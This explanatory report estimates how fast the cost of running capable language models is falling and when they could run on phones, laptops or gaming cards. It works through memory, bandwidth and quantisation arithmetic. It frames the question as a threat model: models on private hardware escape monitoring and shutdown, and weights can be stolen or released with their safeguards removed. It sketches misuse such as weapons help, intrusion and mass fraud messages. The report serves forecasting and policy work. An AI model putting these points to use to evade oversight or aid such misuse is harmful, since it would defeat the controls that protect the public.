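# How far the cost of capable AI has fallen, and when such systems could run on modest hardware

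## What is being estimated: the costs of creating, reproducing and running a model

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and extends it by repeatedly computing which piece is likely to come next and adding it. The most capable models at any given date, called frontier models, run in data centres on many specialised chips. But the computation needed for a given level of ability falls from year to year, so a model with an ability that first required a data centre may later run on a laptop. People who assess threats want to know when this will happen, because no company can monitor or switch off a model on someone else's laptop. People who write laws that apply above a certain amount of computing power want to know too.

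"The cost of AI" can mean at least three sums of money, which differ by factors of thousands or millions, so any estimate must start with a choice among them.

### Parameters, tokens and two rules of thumb

A model consists mostly of parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what it computes. A model's size is its number of parameters, which ranges from a few billion for small models to a trillion or more for the largest. People in the field also call the parameters "weights", especially when they mean the file that holds them. The model handles text in tokens, units that are on average a little shorter than a word, so 1,000 tokens make roughly 750 words of English.

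Training sets the model's parameters. The developer starts with random values, has the model predict each next token in a huge body of text, and after each batch of predictions adjusts every parameter slightly to make the right tokens more likely. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, divides training into two main stages. Pre-training on general data takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Post-training refines the result with chosen examples and with rewards for good answers. Inference is the use of the finished model, which leaves the parameters unchanged.

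The unit of computation is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. For a standard transformer, the network design behind most current language models, two rules of thumb give the amounts:

- Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens
- Inference compute ≈ 2 × parameters, for each token

The 2 arises because a transformer uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition when it processes a token. Training runs this forward pass and then a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change. At every layer, the backward pass does two calculations, each about the size of the forward pass's: one for the layer's parameters and one for the signal passed back to the previous layer. This adds 4 operations per parameter, for a total of 6.

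Take a model with 8 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens. Training needs 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 9.6 × 10²² FLOP. Inference needs 2 × (8 × 10⁹) = 1.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token, or 1.6 × 10¹³ for an answer of 1,000 tokens. Suppose that one data-centre chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Alone, it would need about seven and a half years for the training and a twenty-fifth of a second for the answer. (Real answers take longer, because memory usually sets the pace.)

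Both rules are approximate. They leave out attention, the step in which a transformer relates each token to earlier ones, and this omission starts to matter with very long texts. For a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of its parameters for each token, the rules apply to those active parameters rather than the total. The inference rule also covers tokens the model reads, so a long prompt takes computation even if the answer is one word.

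### Three costs that are easy to confuse

Creating an ability costs the most the first time. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the data, specialised labour and computation for a leading system built from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The training rule covers only the final run, so it omits salaries and failed experiments.

Reproducing an ability later costs less than creating it did. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz give an example from image recognition. Training a program to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They attribute the fall to cheaper chips and better algorithms. At the rates they quote, the two together would cut the cost by a factor of about 160 over four years, reasonably close to the factor of 200 or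 more in the example. But an image classifier is very different from a language model, so the example is little evidence of how fast reproduction costs fall for the systems that worry people now.

Latecomers also benefit from distillation, the training of a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. According to Bengio and colleagues, some researchers have tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples from a state-of-the-art system. That figure covers only the final tuning of a base model that someone had already paid to train. Distillation also depends on an existing model's outputs, so it helps reproduce abilities but cannot by itself produce one that no model yet has.

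Running a finished copy is by far the smallest of the three costs. Dividing the rule of thumb for training by the one for running shows that training takes as much computation as processing three times the training tokens. For the 8-billion-parameter model, that is 6 trillion tokens, more than any individual will ever use. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour for the data-centre chip, the training run costs about $200,000, and the arithmetic for a million tokens of output costs about 3 cents. That rises to only 33 cents if the chip spends nine tenths of its time waiting for memory.

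Inference is the smallest cost for one user's copy, but a company that serves hundreds of millions of people can spend more on inference in total than it spent on training. The cost of a task also depends on how many tokens the model uses. Many recent models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and a model that writes 50,000 tokens to solve a problem uses fifty times the computation of one that solves it in 1,000.

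The running cost is usually the one that matters for a forecast about modest hardware, because anyone who has the weights can skip the costs of creating and reproducing the model. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. Heim and Pilz call the resulting spread of abilities irreversible, and Bengio and colleagues add that users can more easily remove the safeguards and can use the models unmonitored. A thief who copies the weights of an unpublished model avoids the same two costs and has much the same freedom from safeguards and monitoring.

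Reproduction costs still matter. A stolen frontier model is too large to fit on a laptop, so before an ability reaches a laptop, somebody has to train a small model that has it and then release that model or lose control of it. Reproduction cost determines how many organisations could train such a model. If fifty can afford to, the chance that at least one publishes the result is much higher than if only three can.

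### What makes AI cheaper, and what counts as algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance, with hardware held constant. *AI software progress*, by the research group Epoch AI, uses the term in nearly the same way, to cover better algorithms, data and training techniques, all of which let a model reach the same capabilities with less computation. Only some of the five main reasons why AI gets cheaper count as algorithmic progress.

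- Better chips perform more operations per dollar. The number of operations stays the same, so this is hardware progress.
- Better training methods and data reduce the FLOP needed for a given result. This is algorithmic progress in the plain sense.
- Smaller models of equal ability count only if they also took less computation to train. A developer can halve the parameters and train on four times as many tokens. By the rules above, that doubles the training compute and halves the cost of every token afterwards. The user gains, but the developer has traded one cost for another with no new method at all.
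- Better serving software keeps chips busier, for instance by handling many users' requests together. It mostly lowers the cost per token without changing the computation needed to reach the ability, so it does not count.
- Competition between sellers cuts profit margins. Prices fall and the computation is unchanged.

The most common error is to treat a fall in the price of a commercial service as a measure of algorithmic progress, when it combines all five factors. Adding an allowance for better chips then counts the chips twice. The opposite error is to ignore smaller models because they do not count as algorithmic progress, even though they may matter more than anything else on the list for a forecast about laptops.

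### Four classes of hardware

"Modest hardware" also needs a definition. Four classes of hardware cover most questions, and memory is the best way to separate them, because a model that does not fit in memory runs very slowly or not at all.

| Class | Reference machine | Memory | Price, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | iPhone 18 Pro | 12 GB | $1,199 |
| Laptop | Any laptop with 32 GB | 32 GB | Up to $2,500 (a ceiling chosen for the definition) |
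| Single gaming graphics card | Nvidia RTX 5090 | 32 GB | About $6,500 for the card |
| Small server | Four RTX 5090s in one machine | 128 GB | About $26,000 for the cards |

The phone's price comes from MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Starts at $1,199, Pro Max at $1,299* (2026). Its memory size is less certain because it comes from Smartprix's *Apple iPhone 18 Pro*, a page on a product-listing site. The laptop figure is an assumption rather than a market price, because the price of a 32 GB laptop also depends on its processor, screen and storage. NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* specification lists 32 GB of memory for the graphics card, and TechSpot's *The Best GPUs of 2026* (2026) gives its price as $6,500 at the end of November. Cheaper cards with 16 GB are available, and GamesRadar+'s *The best Black Friday deal on an RTX 5070 Ti rig* priced a complete computer with one at $2,800. The small server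 needs software to split the model across its four cards. A server with eight data-centre chips of 80 GB each has five times as much memory, and a question about such a machine should name it separately.

The memory shortage of 2026 has raised these prices, but unevenly. The RTX 5090 once sold for under $2,000. By about the start of September it cost $5,000 or more, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000*, and by mid-November Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models* found nothing below $6,599 at a large American retailer. Other cards rose too, by 35% in three months according to TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026), which tracks the lowest in-stock prices in ten countries. The phone's price rose by only $100, or 9%, although Lilly's *Apple's iPhone 18 Pro Part Costs Explode 38% On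 Soaring Memory Prices* (2026) had reported before the launch that its parts might cost 38% more, partly because of a new chip process.

The card makers Asus and Gigabyte blamed the memory shortage for their January price increases, The Next Web reported. TechSpot lists three causes: memory costs, demand for AI chips, and manufacturers' preference for more profitable business hardware. A rough calculation suggests that the last two matter a lot for the top card. Its price has risen by about $4,500, or $140 per gigabyte of memory, while the phone's has risen by about $8 per gigabyte. The two devices use different kinds of memory, and Apple may have absorbed part of the increase, but such a wide gap seems to reflect scarcity of the card itself more than the cost of its memory.

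A forecaster would do better to define the hardware class by memory and record the price with its date. A question about "hardware under $2,000" would once have included a 32 GB graphics card but now excludes it, though no AI model has changed.

### A question with an answer

"When will frontier AI run on a laptop?" has no answer, because the frontier moves and "run" could mean one word a minute. A usable question fixes an ability and a test for it, a hardware class, a minimum speed, an actor and a date. For example:

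> Before 1 January 2029, will the public be able to download a model that scores at least 164 on Epoch AI's software-engineering index while running at 10 tokens per second or more on one graphics card with 32 GB of memory?

The threshold of 164 is the software engineering score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The threshold has to be tied to a specific ability because different models can lead on different abilities. That month, Epoch AI ranked Astra first on its general index, with 166 against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but Fable led on software engineering by 167 to 164. The threshold should be fixed in advance, along with the version of the test, the tools the model may use and the number of attempts. Even then, the score is only a proxy for ability. Bengio and colleagues warn of an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on standard tests do not reliably predict usefulness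 in real work.

The word "while" in the example means that the version running on the card must itself pass the test. To fit a model onto a small machine, people usually store its parameters with fewer bits each, which loses some accuracy. A score from the full-size original therefore doesn't establish how well the compressed copy performs.

Ten tokens per second is somewhat faster than most people read, so it is fast enough for conversation. It may be too slow for an agent, a model that works through a long task on its own. A task of 100,000 tokens takes almost three hours at that speed, and more than a day at one token per second. The minimum speed should depend on the use the forecaster has in mind.

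Which of the three costs applies depends on who wants the model. A member of the public who downloads a model's weights pays only to run it. A company that wants the same ability without relying on anyone's release has to pay to reproduce it. An intelligence service that can steal the weights may not need a release or a training budget, only a machine large enough to run them.

A single year doesn't show how unsure the forecaster is about the date. It is better to give a probability for the stated deadline, or the three dates by which the event has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. Someone planning defences may need the 10% date more than the 50% date.

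## Calculating whether a model fits on a machine and how fast it runs

A model fits on a machine if the machine's memory can hold the model's parameters, its working context and some overhead. How fast the model generates text depends mostly on how quickly the machine can move the parameters from memory to the processor. Both calculations need only multiplication and division, so a forecaster can take a few minutes to check most claims that a model "runs on a laptop".

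### Memory for the parameters

> Memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8 + context cache + overhead

Developers commonly release models with 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per parameter. At that precision, a 30-billion-parameter model takes 60 GB, almost twice the memory of a 32 GB RTX 5090. Quantisation, which stores each parameter in fewer bits, cuts this to 15 GB at 4 bits.

Real files are somewhat larger. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the download page for an August 2026 open-weight model, offers two versions at "approximately 4-bit precision", of 16.8 and 19.7 GB. The model's text component has about 27.8 billion parameters, so the files use 4.8 and 5.7 bits per parameter. Such conversions usually keep the most sensitive parameters at higher precision and also store scaling factors for turning the short numbers back into long ones.

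Overhead is the scratch space the software needs while it runs. A Lenovo sizing guide adds 20% to the size of the parameters, so 15 GB of parameters would need 18 GB. This estimate is good enough for short texts on a graphics card. A laptop's memory also has to hold the operating system and other programs, so a 32 GB laptop might have 25 GB free.

### The context cache

A flat 20% fails for long texts, because the context cache grows with the length of the text. To avoid repeating the attention step's work on earlier tokens each time the model writes a new one, the software stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each earlier token at each layer. Engineers call this store the KV cache. *MCF* (2026), a paper on running models with long contexts, gives its size:

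> Cache bytes per token = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per number

The 2 stands for the key and the value. Attention runs as several parallel calculations called heads. "KV heads" counts the separate sets of keys and values, and the head dimension is how many numbers each key or value contains. Muse Glimmer has 52 layers, 2 KV heads and a head dimension of 128, which comes to 53,248 bytes per token at 2 bytes per number. A chat of 2,000 tokens needs 0.1 GB, but 131,072 tokens, the context length Meta lists, would need 7 GB.

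The cache would be far larger without some newer variants of attention. Muse Glimmer has 32 query heads, the heads that look things up in the cache. If each had its own keys and values, as in the original transformer, the cache for the full context would take 112 GB. Grouped-query attention makes 16 query heads share one set, which reduces the cache to 7 GB. Three quarters of the layers also use a sliding window that covers only the last 2,048 tokens, so the software can discard anything older from those layers. This reduces the cache to 1.8 GB. Another variant replaces the growing cache with a running summary of fixed size. According to the model card for *Kimi K3*, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, 69 of its 93 layers use this variant.

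Models of similar size can differ a lot in how much cache they need per token. Raschka's *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes* gives 52 KiB for Muse Glimmer (a KiB is 1,024 bytes), 64 KiB for Qwen3.6 27B and 840 KiB for Gemma 4 31B. The Gemma figure overstates the memory needed for a long text because it counts every layer, and five out of six of Gemma's layers use a sliding window, so their cache stops growing early on.

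Context matters most for agents. A chat may end after a few thousand tokens, but an agent keeps its instructions, the files it has opened, the output of its tools and its own reasoning in context, and NVIDIA notes that one session may involve several tool calls in sequence. For evaluations, Meta suggests giving each of four parallel runs the full 131,072 tokens, which takes 7.3 GB by the formula. With the 19.7 GB version of the model, 1.4 GB for the component that reads images and 1.6 GB for an optional component that speeds up writing, the total is 30 GB. That leaves 2 GB free on a 32 GB card, rather than the 12 GB expected from counting only the parameters.

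Too little context can also distort a test of a model's ability. Meta warns that Muse Glimmer gives no answer when it runs out of context and the software reports no error, so an evaluator may record a failure caused by too little memory as a wrong answer.

### Speed

To write a token, the machine has to read all the parameters that the model uses for it. For a single user, this reading takes much longer than the arithmetic, and as *ThAME* (2026), a proposal for a new chip, explains, it leaves the arithmetic units idle. Hence the upper limit:

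> Tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

TechPowerUp lists the RTX 5090's memory bandwidth as 1.79 TB per second. The card can therefore generate at most 119 tokens per second with a 15 GB model, or one every 8.4 milliseconds. Computing each token takes about 6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, or 0.6 milliseconds if the card sustains 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, which is a cautious assumption.

The limit predicts real speeds fairly well. JAX's technical guide *How To Scale Your Model* describes it as often accurate to within a factor of 1.5 when the cache is small. Meta's measurements are consistent with this. On an RTX 5090, the limit for the 16.8 GB file is 107 tokens per second, and Meta measured 74.9.

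With speculative decoding, Meta also measured 233.4 tokens per second on the same card, which is above the calculated limit. A small "drafter" model proposes a block of 16 tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, keeping those that match what it would have written. Reading the parameters once then yields several tokens. The formula therefore limits passes per second, and a forecaster needs to know whether a quoted speed includes a drafter.

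A model processes a prompt faster than it writes a response for a similar reason. All the prompt's tokens are available at the start, so the machine can process many of them each time it reads the parameters, until arithmetic speed becomes the limit.

A long context slows text generation because the machine has to read the cache as well as the parameters. At Muse Glimmer's full context, reading the extra 1.8 GB reduces speed by about 10%. If all 32 heads had their own keys and values, reading the cache would take longer than reading the parameters once the context passed about 20,000 tokens. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) makes the general point that one can calculate this crossover exactly.

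Most laptops have much slower memory than a graphics card. Meta measured 23.7 tokens per second on a high-end MacBook with Apple's M4 Max chip. An ordinary laptop might read 90 GB per second from memory, which would limit the same model to about 5 tokens per second. The model fits in 32 GB, but at that speed it would generate text more slowly than most people read.

### Why mixture of experts saves bandwidth but not storage

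In a mixture of experts, many layers replace the single large network of a dense model with a set of small networks, called experts. *Local Inference of LLMs on Long Contexts* (2026) explains that a gate scores the experts for each token, and only the few with the highest scores run. Kimi K3 uses 16 of 896. This saves arithmetic, and it saves bandwidth because the machine reads only the chosen experts. But the next token may need different experts, so the machine has to store all of them. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) lists mixture of experts among the trends that make inference harder because it increases the memory needed.

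The table applies the two formulas to an RTX 5090, leaving out cache and overhead. Where a model does not fit, the speed listed is what the bandwidth would allow if the card had enough memory.

| Model | Memory for parameters | Read per token | Upper limit, tokens per second | Fits in 32 GB? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 30 billion, 16 bits | 60 GB | 60 GB | 30 | No |
| Dense, 30 billion, 4 bits | 15 GB | 15 GB | 119 | Yes |
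| Mixture, 30 billion with 3 billion active, 4 bits | 15 GB | 1.5 GB | 1,190 | Yes |
| Mixture, 1 trillion with 32 billion active, 4 bits | 500 GB | 16 GB | 112 | No |

In theory, the small mixture is ten times faster than the dense model. The gain is smaller in practice because some of the work per token doesn't shrink with the active parameters. Sleeping Robots' *Running a 744B Model on Strix Halo with Colibri*, a hobbyist's test report, gives 33.5 tokens per second for a 35-billion-parameter mixture with 3 billion active, against 5.4 for a dense 27-billion-parameter model on the same AMD desktop. The mixture is about six times faster, compared with the nine times expected from active parameters alone. Slow machines can fall much further below the theoretical limit. JustVugg's *colibrì*, the documentation of a program for running large models at home, reports only 2.1 tokens per second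 for a similar mixture on a laptop with an ordinary Intel processor.

The trillion-parameter row matches *Kimi K2 Thinking*, an open-weight model with 32 billion active parameters that its developer released at 4 bits. It reads about as much data per token as the dense 30-billion-parameter model but needs 33 times the memory. The parameters alone would fill sixteen RTX 5090s, costing about $104,000 in late 2026. A server with eight 80 GB data-centre chips could hold them with 140 GB left over. Counting active parameters instead of total ones is probably the most damaging error in this calculation, because it gives only 16 GB and leads the forecaster to conclude wrongly that a trillion-parameter model already runs on a gaming card.

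### Running a model from disk

A model that exceeds memory can still run if the software leaves part of it on the disk and fetches the parameters used for each token. This works badly for dense models, which use every parameter for every token, and much better for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some. Hobbyists were already running mixture-of-experts models this way in March 2026, when Willison (2026) described a trillion-parameter model running on a MacBook with 96 GB of memory and a 397-billion-parameter model running on an iPhone at 0.6 tokens per second.

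The best-known demonstration is Colibrì, which JustVugg wrote to run GLM-5.2, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model with 744 billion parameters. *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model* (Ferreira, 2026) reported in July that Colibrì ran the model on a computer with 25 GB of memory, at 0.05 to 0.1 tokens per second. The model takes up 1.5 TB at 16 bits per parameter, but Colibrì uses a 4-bit version of about 370 GB, according to the download page for *GLM-5.2*.

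The disk's bandwidth determines the speed. *Getting GLM 5.2 running on my slow computer* explains that the parts every token uses, 9.9 GB at 4 bits, stay in memory. The experts, 256 in each of 75 layers and about 19 MB each, stay on disk. The model card for the successor, *GLM-5.3 for colibrì (int4-gs64)*, which has the same layout, lists 8 active experts per layer. A token therefore needs 75 × 8 = 600 experts, or 11.4 GB. Ferreira gives the drive's speed as 1 GB per second, so each token takes about 11 seconds, or 0.09 tokens per second. The RTX 5090's memory is about 1,800 times faster than that drive.

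More memory and a faster drive help, since the software can keep frequently used experts in memory. Sleeping Robots tried Colibrì on a desktop with 128 GB of memory and a drive that delivered 3 GB per second, and reached 0.42 tokens per second at best, with a setting that skips the least important experts. The machine spent 40% of the time waiting for the disk and 47% on the experts' arithmetic, so even an infinitely fast drive would have raised the speed only to about 0.7 tokens per second. JustVugg lists 1.83 tokens per second for the same processor and amount of memory, after the program had learned which experts to keep. The fourfold gap between such similar machines is a good reason to check the drive, settings and warm-up before using either figure in a forecast.

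Speculative decoding tripled Muse Glimmer's speed on the graphics card, but it made Colibrì slower in this test. Each drafted token needs its own experts, so the machine had to load about 914 experts per token, compared with 331 without drafting.

Long contexts are a further obstacle on the 25 GB machine. GLM's attention compresses the keys and values from 32,768 numbers per token and layer to 576, but JustVugg still puts their size at 11.9 GB for a context of 131,072 tokens with GLM-5.3. With the parts of the model that must stay in memory, the total would be about 22 GB. The short chats in the demonstration are therefore weak evidence of how well the model would work as an agent on this machine.

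A model runs much faster if all of it fits in memory. *GLM-5.2 on a 4× GB10 cluster* reports 20 to 22 tokens per second with 15% of the experts removed and the rest spread over four small Nvidia desktop machines.

### When a slow model is still a threat

A model can run on a machine and still be too slow to be useful. The time it takes to finish a whole task shows this better than tokens per second does. The times below include only the time spent generating text.

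| Set-up | Tokens per second | Answer of 1,000 tokens | Agent's task of 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 from disk, 25 GB machine | 0.1 | 2.8 hours | 11.6 days |
| GLM-5.2 from disk, 128 GB desktop | 0.42 | 40 minutes | 2.8 days |
| GLM-5.2 in memory, four desktops | 20 | 50 seconds | 1.4 hours |
| Muse Glimmer, one RTX 5090, no drafter | 75 | 13 seconds | 22 minutes |

Slow output doesn't protect against someone who needs only a few good answers and has months to get them. A person seeking technical help with a weapon could ask a question in the evening and read the reply the next day. Someone could also have a modest amount of stolen code checked for weaknesses overnight; Sleeping Robots suggests overnight code review as a practical use of Colibrì. Waiting for answers is less practical with models that reason at length first. A 50,000-token chain of reasoning would take almost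 six days on the 25 GB machine, and a user may need several attempts.

These speeds are too slow for threats that depend on quick reactions. A fraudster's chatbot has to reply within seconds, and Ferreira puts the speed needed for real-time use at 20 to 30 tokens per second. An agent that breaks into a network this slowly gives the defenders days to notice it. Extra machines don't help, because the agent must see the result of each command before it chooses the next.

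Extra machines do speed up high-volume work, such as writing thousands of fraudulent messages, because each message is independent. Ten thousand messages of 100 tokens would take one 25 GB machine 116 days, and ten such machines about 12. But this work rarely needs a 744-billion-parameter model. Muse Glimmer on a single card could write the same messages in under four hours, so the timing of high-volume misuse depends mainly on when a model that fits in memory becomes good enough.

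## Shrinking a model: quantisation, pruning and distillation

A developer can make a model fit on a smaller machine by storing each parameter in fewer bits (quantisation), by deleting parameters (pruning) or by training a smaller model to imitate the large one (distillation). Quantisation takes the least computing. A developer can quantise a 7-billion-parameter model in under an hour on one data-centre chip, whereas distillation needs a training run.

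### Rounding parameters to a grid

A parameter stored in 16 bits can take about 65,000 values. In 4 bits it can take only 16, so the software has to round it coarsely. *1-Bit Wonder* (Maskey, Eichenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method. The software divides a group of parameters by a scale factor, rounds the results to whole numbers from −7 to 7, and stores those numbers along with the factor. When the model runs, the software multiplies each number by the factor to approximately recover the original parameter.

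Take six parameters, the largest of which is 0.70 in size. The scale factor is 0.70 ÷ 7 = 0.1.

| Step | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.31 | −0.12 | 0.06 | −0.70 | 0.17 | 0.48 |
| Divided by 0.1 | 3.1 | −1.2 | 0.6 | −7.0 | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| Stored | 3 | −1 | 1 | −7 | 2 | 5 |
| Restored | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Every restored value is within 0.04 of the original. But a single outlier can make the other values much less accurate. If the fourth parameter were −7.0, the scale factor would rise to 1.0 and the other five parameters would all round to zero.

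To limit this damage, the software gives each small block of parameters its own scale factor. A 16-bit factor for every 64 parameters adds 16 ÷ 64 = 0.25 bits per parameter, so such a "4-bit" format uses 4.25 bits per parameter.

Calibration reduces the damage further. A layer of the model multiplies each parameter by an input and adds up the products. If all six inputs are 1, the original parameters give 0.20 and the restored ones give 0.30. Rounding 0.06 down to 0 instead of up to 0.1 makes that parameter less accurate but brings the sum back to 0.20. To find such choices, the software runs sample text through the model, records the inputs to each layer, and looks for the rounding that changes the layer's outputs least.

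*Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of quantisation method can matter. Before quantisation, Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, solved 23 of 30 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. After plain rounding to 4 bits, it solved 15. It solved 22 with GPTQ, which adjusts the parameters not yet rounded to offset each rounding error, and 24 with AWQ, which protects the parameters that are multiplied by large inputs.

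### Giving sensitive parameters more bits

Rate–distortion theory, a branch of information theory, asks how few bits are enough to keep the error below a tolerated level. Young (2025), in *Radio*, applies it to a model's parameters. For a group of parameters stored in B bits each, the error in the model's output is roughly

> Error ≈ sensitivity × variance × 2^(−2B)

Sensitivity measures how strongly the output responds to small changes in the group, and variance measures how widely its parameters spread. The error is squared, so each extra bit divides it by four. The best allocation is the one in which moving a bit from one group to another no longer helps:

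> B = ½ log₂(sensitivity × variance) + a constant

The constant sets the average number of bits. If two groups of equal size have products of 16 and 1, and the budget averages 4 bits, the formula gives them 5 and 3 bits respectively, for a total error of 16/1,024 + 1/64 = 0.031. Giving each group 4 bits would produce a file of the same size with about twice the error, 17/256 = 0.066.

Radio estimates the sensitivities from 128 text samples, assigns each group between 0 and 8 bits, quantises the model and repeats the process up to 64 times. It also makes the grid finer where more parameters fall. Young measured the results by perplexity. A perplexity of 6 means that the model's uncertainty about the next token is equivalent to a choice among 6 equally likely ones. Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023, had a perplexity of 5.47 at full precision, 5.57 at 4 bits, 6.04 at 3 bits, 7.05 at 2.4 bits and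 9.47 at 2.1 bits.

Radio's advantage over other methods is small at 3 and 4 bits. At 4 bits, AWQ reached a perplexity of 5.60. The gap is wider at 2.2 bits, where Radio reached 8.39 and the best rival that Young tested reached 9.66. Young also added Radio's parts one at a time to a 13-billion-parameter model at 3 bits. Better grid spacing alone cut perplexity from about 3,200 to 13.3. Allocating bits unevenly then lowered it to 12.7, and the finer grid lowered it to 12.3, compared with 12.1 for the original model. Cleverer allocation could therefore add little more at 3 bits.

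Hobbyists apply the same idea by hand. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a community article, describes a version of DeepSeek V4 Flash, a mixture-of-experts model with 284 billion parameters. This version stores most experts at about 2 bits per parameter and the more sensitive parts at 8. The file takes 80.8 GB, an average of about 2.3 bits per parameter.

### How much accuracy is lost at each precision

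*Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues, 2025) compared five models at 16, 8 and 4 bits on long documents and long answers. The download page for prism-ml's *Ternary Bonsai 27B gguf*, a very low-bit version of Qwen3.6-27B, gives scores for several versions of the Qwen model. Ranges in the table cover different quantisation methods.

| Bits per parameter | Model and tests | Score at 16 bits | Score after quantisation | Source |
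|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Five models, five long-text tests | Varies | Less than 1 point lower on average | Mekala and colleagues |
| 5.2 | Qwen3.6-27B, 15 tests | 85.1 | 85.0 | prism-ml |
| 4 | Five models, five long-text tests | Varies | 1.8 to 6.9 points lower on average | Mekala and colleagues |
| 4 | Qwen3-30B, six reasoning tests | 74.8 | 74.1 to 77.3 | Lian and colleagues |
| 4 | Qwen3-4B, six reasoning tests | 72.5 | 61.2 to 73.2 | Lian and colleagues |
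| 3 | Qwen3-30B, six reasoning tests | 74.8 | 64.4 to 74.7 | Lian and colleagues |
| 3 | Qwen3-4B, six reasoning tests | 72.5 | 45.7 to 67.1 | Lian and colleagues |
| 2.8 | Qwen3.6-27B, 15 tests | 85.1 | 72.7 | prism-ml |

Lian and colleagues used at most 100 questions per test, so differences of a point or two mean little, and a few quantised versions score above the original by luck. The results show more clearly that quantising to 8 bits barely lowers scores, and that 4 bits lowers them only a little if the model is large and the method good. At 3 bits, whether a small model remains useful can depend on the method.

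As with Muse Glimmer, the files use more bits per parameter than their labels suggest. The 5.2-bit version in the table is called "4-bit", and the 2.8-bit version is called "2-bit".

### Which abilities suffer first

Multiple-choice tests greatly understate the damage. At 2.8 bits, Qwen3.6-27B still scored 88.9 on MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, down from 93.4. On the 2026 AIME problems it fell from 93.3 to 57.5, and on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 87.8 to 56.4. Young's results for Llama 2 7B at 3 bits are similar. The average on multiple-choice questions fell from 64.8 to 62.8, while the score on school mathematics problems fell from 14.1 to 7.8. (The paper's table swaps the two full-precision figures, 64.8 and 14.1.) A long solution gives the model many chances to make an error that spoils the rest.

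Quantised models also tend to reason for longer. Lian and colleagues found that at 4 bits, Qwen3-30B quantised with AWQ wrote 14% more reasoning tokens than the original model, and at 3 bits it wrote 33% more. Going from 4 to 3 bits can make a model generate tokens at most a third faster, and for this model the longer reasoning would cancel more than half of that gain. Qwen3-4B at 3 bits wrote almost four times as many tokens as the original, so it would take longer to answer than the 4-bit version despite its smaller file.

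Mekala and colleagues report that 4-bit quantisation also worsens performance on long documents, lowering models' accuracy at finding facts in a 128,000-token text by up to 23 points on average. The effect varied widely between models. On a multilingual version of this test, one 4-bit method lowered Llama 3.1 70B's score by 59 points but raised Qwen 2.5 72B's by 0.6 points.

Quantisation usually reduces accuracy more in other languages than in English. With that method, accuracy across the five models fell by 14 points in widely used languages other than English and by 8.4 points in four less common ones (Hindi, Sesotho, Swahili and Tamil). In English, it fell by at most 4.6 points with any 4-bit method. The evidence for a gap between English and other languages is therefore stronger than the evidence that less common languages suffer most.

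Calibration text may explain part of the gap. In *Language-Conditional Dequantization*, Thomas (2026) quantised two 3-billion-parameter models to 3 bits using English calibration samples. In one of them, perplexity rose by a factor of 4.4 in Arabic and 1.35 in English. A small correction for each language, trained on 256 samples, reversed 70% to 83% of the rise in perplexity for Arabic, Japanese, Chinese and Korean. It recovered only 17% to 28% of the lost accuracy on a knowledge test, averaged over eight languages. The effect may be smaller in large models, since Thomas cites a study that found no such harm in a 70-billion-parameter model at a milder setting.

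Only weak evidence suggests that rare facts are the most likely to disappear. When Mekala and colleagues had models write biographies, 4-bit versions lost the most accuracy, up to 3.7 points, on very famous people. Accuracy on obscure people was already so low that it had little room to fall. Much of the decline came from missing answers rather than wrong ones. Under one method, the share of Llama 3.1 70B's responses without any checkable claim rose from 29% to 52%.

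Quantisation can damage an agent without much changing its final score. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models as customer-service agents for a telephone company. Quantising Gemma 4 31B to 4 bits only lowered its success rate from 66.7% to 65.4%, but the share of its tool calls that named a tool it did not have nearly doubled, from 19.5% to 38.3%. The test allowed ten failed calls per task, so the agent could usually try again. With only two failures allowed, the gap in success rate grew from 1.3 to 16.7 percentage points. Qwen3.6-27B, which rarely called tools it did not have at full precision, showed no significant change.

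Tests that tolerate mistakes may therefore understate the loss on tasks where a mistake has lasting effects, such as breaking into a network without alerting anyone. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) cites earlier tests that support this, in which 4-bit versions lost 1% to 3% on tool use but 10% to 15% on realistic applications. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that 4-bit coding agents can keep their final accuracy but use tools differently and fail in different ways.

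A single test can still make quantisation look more or less harmful than it is. *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (2026) compared how well 8-bit and 4-bit agents recovered from tool failures. The 8-bit version of a Qwen model scored 35 points higher than the 4-bit version with one prompt and 50 points lower with another.

### Models trained at one or two bits

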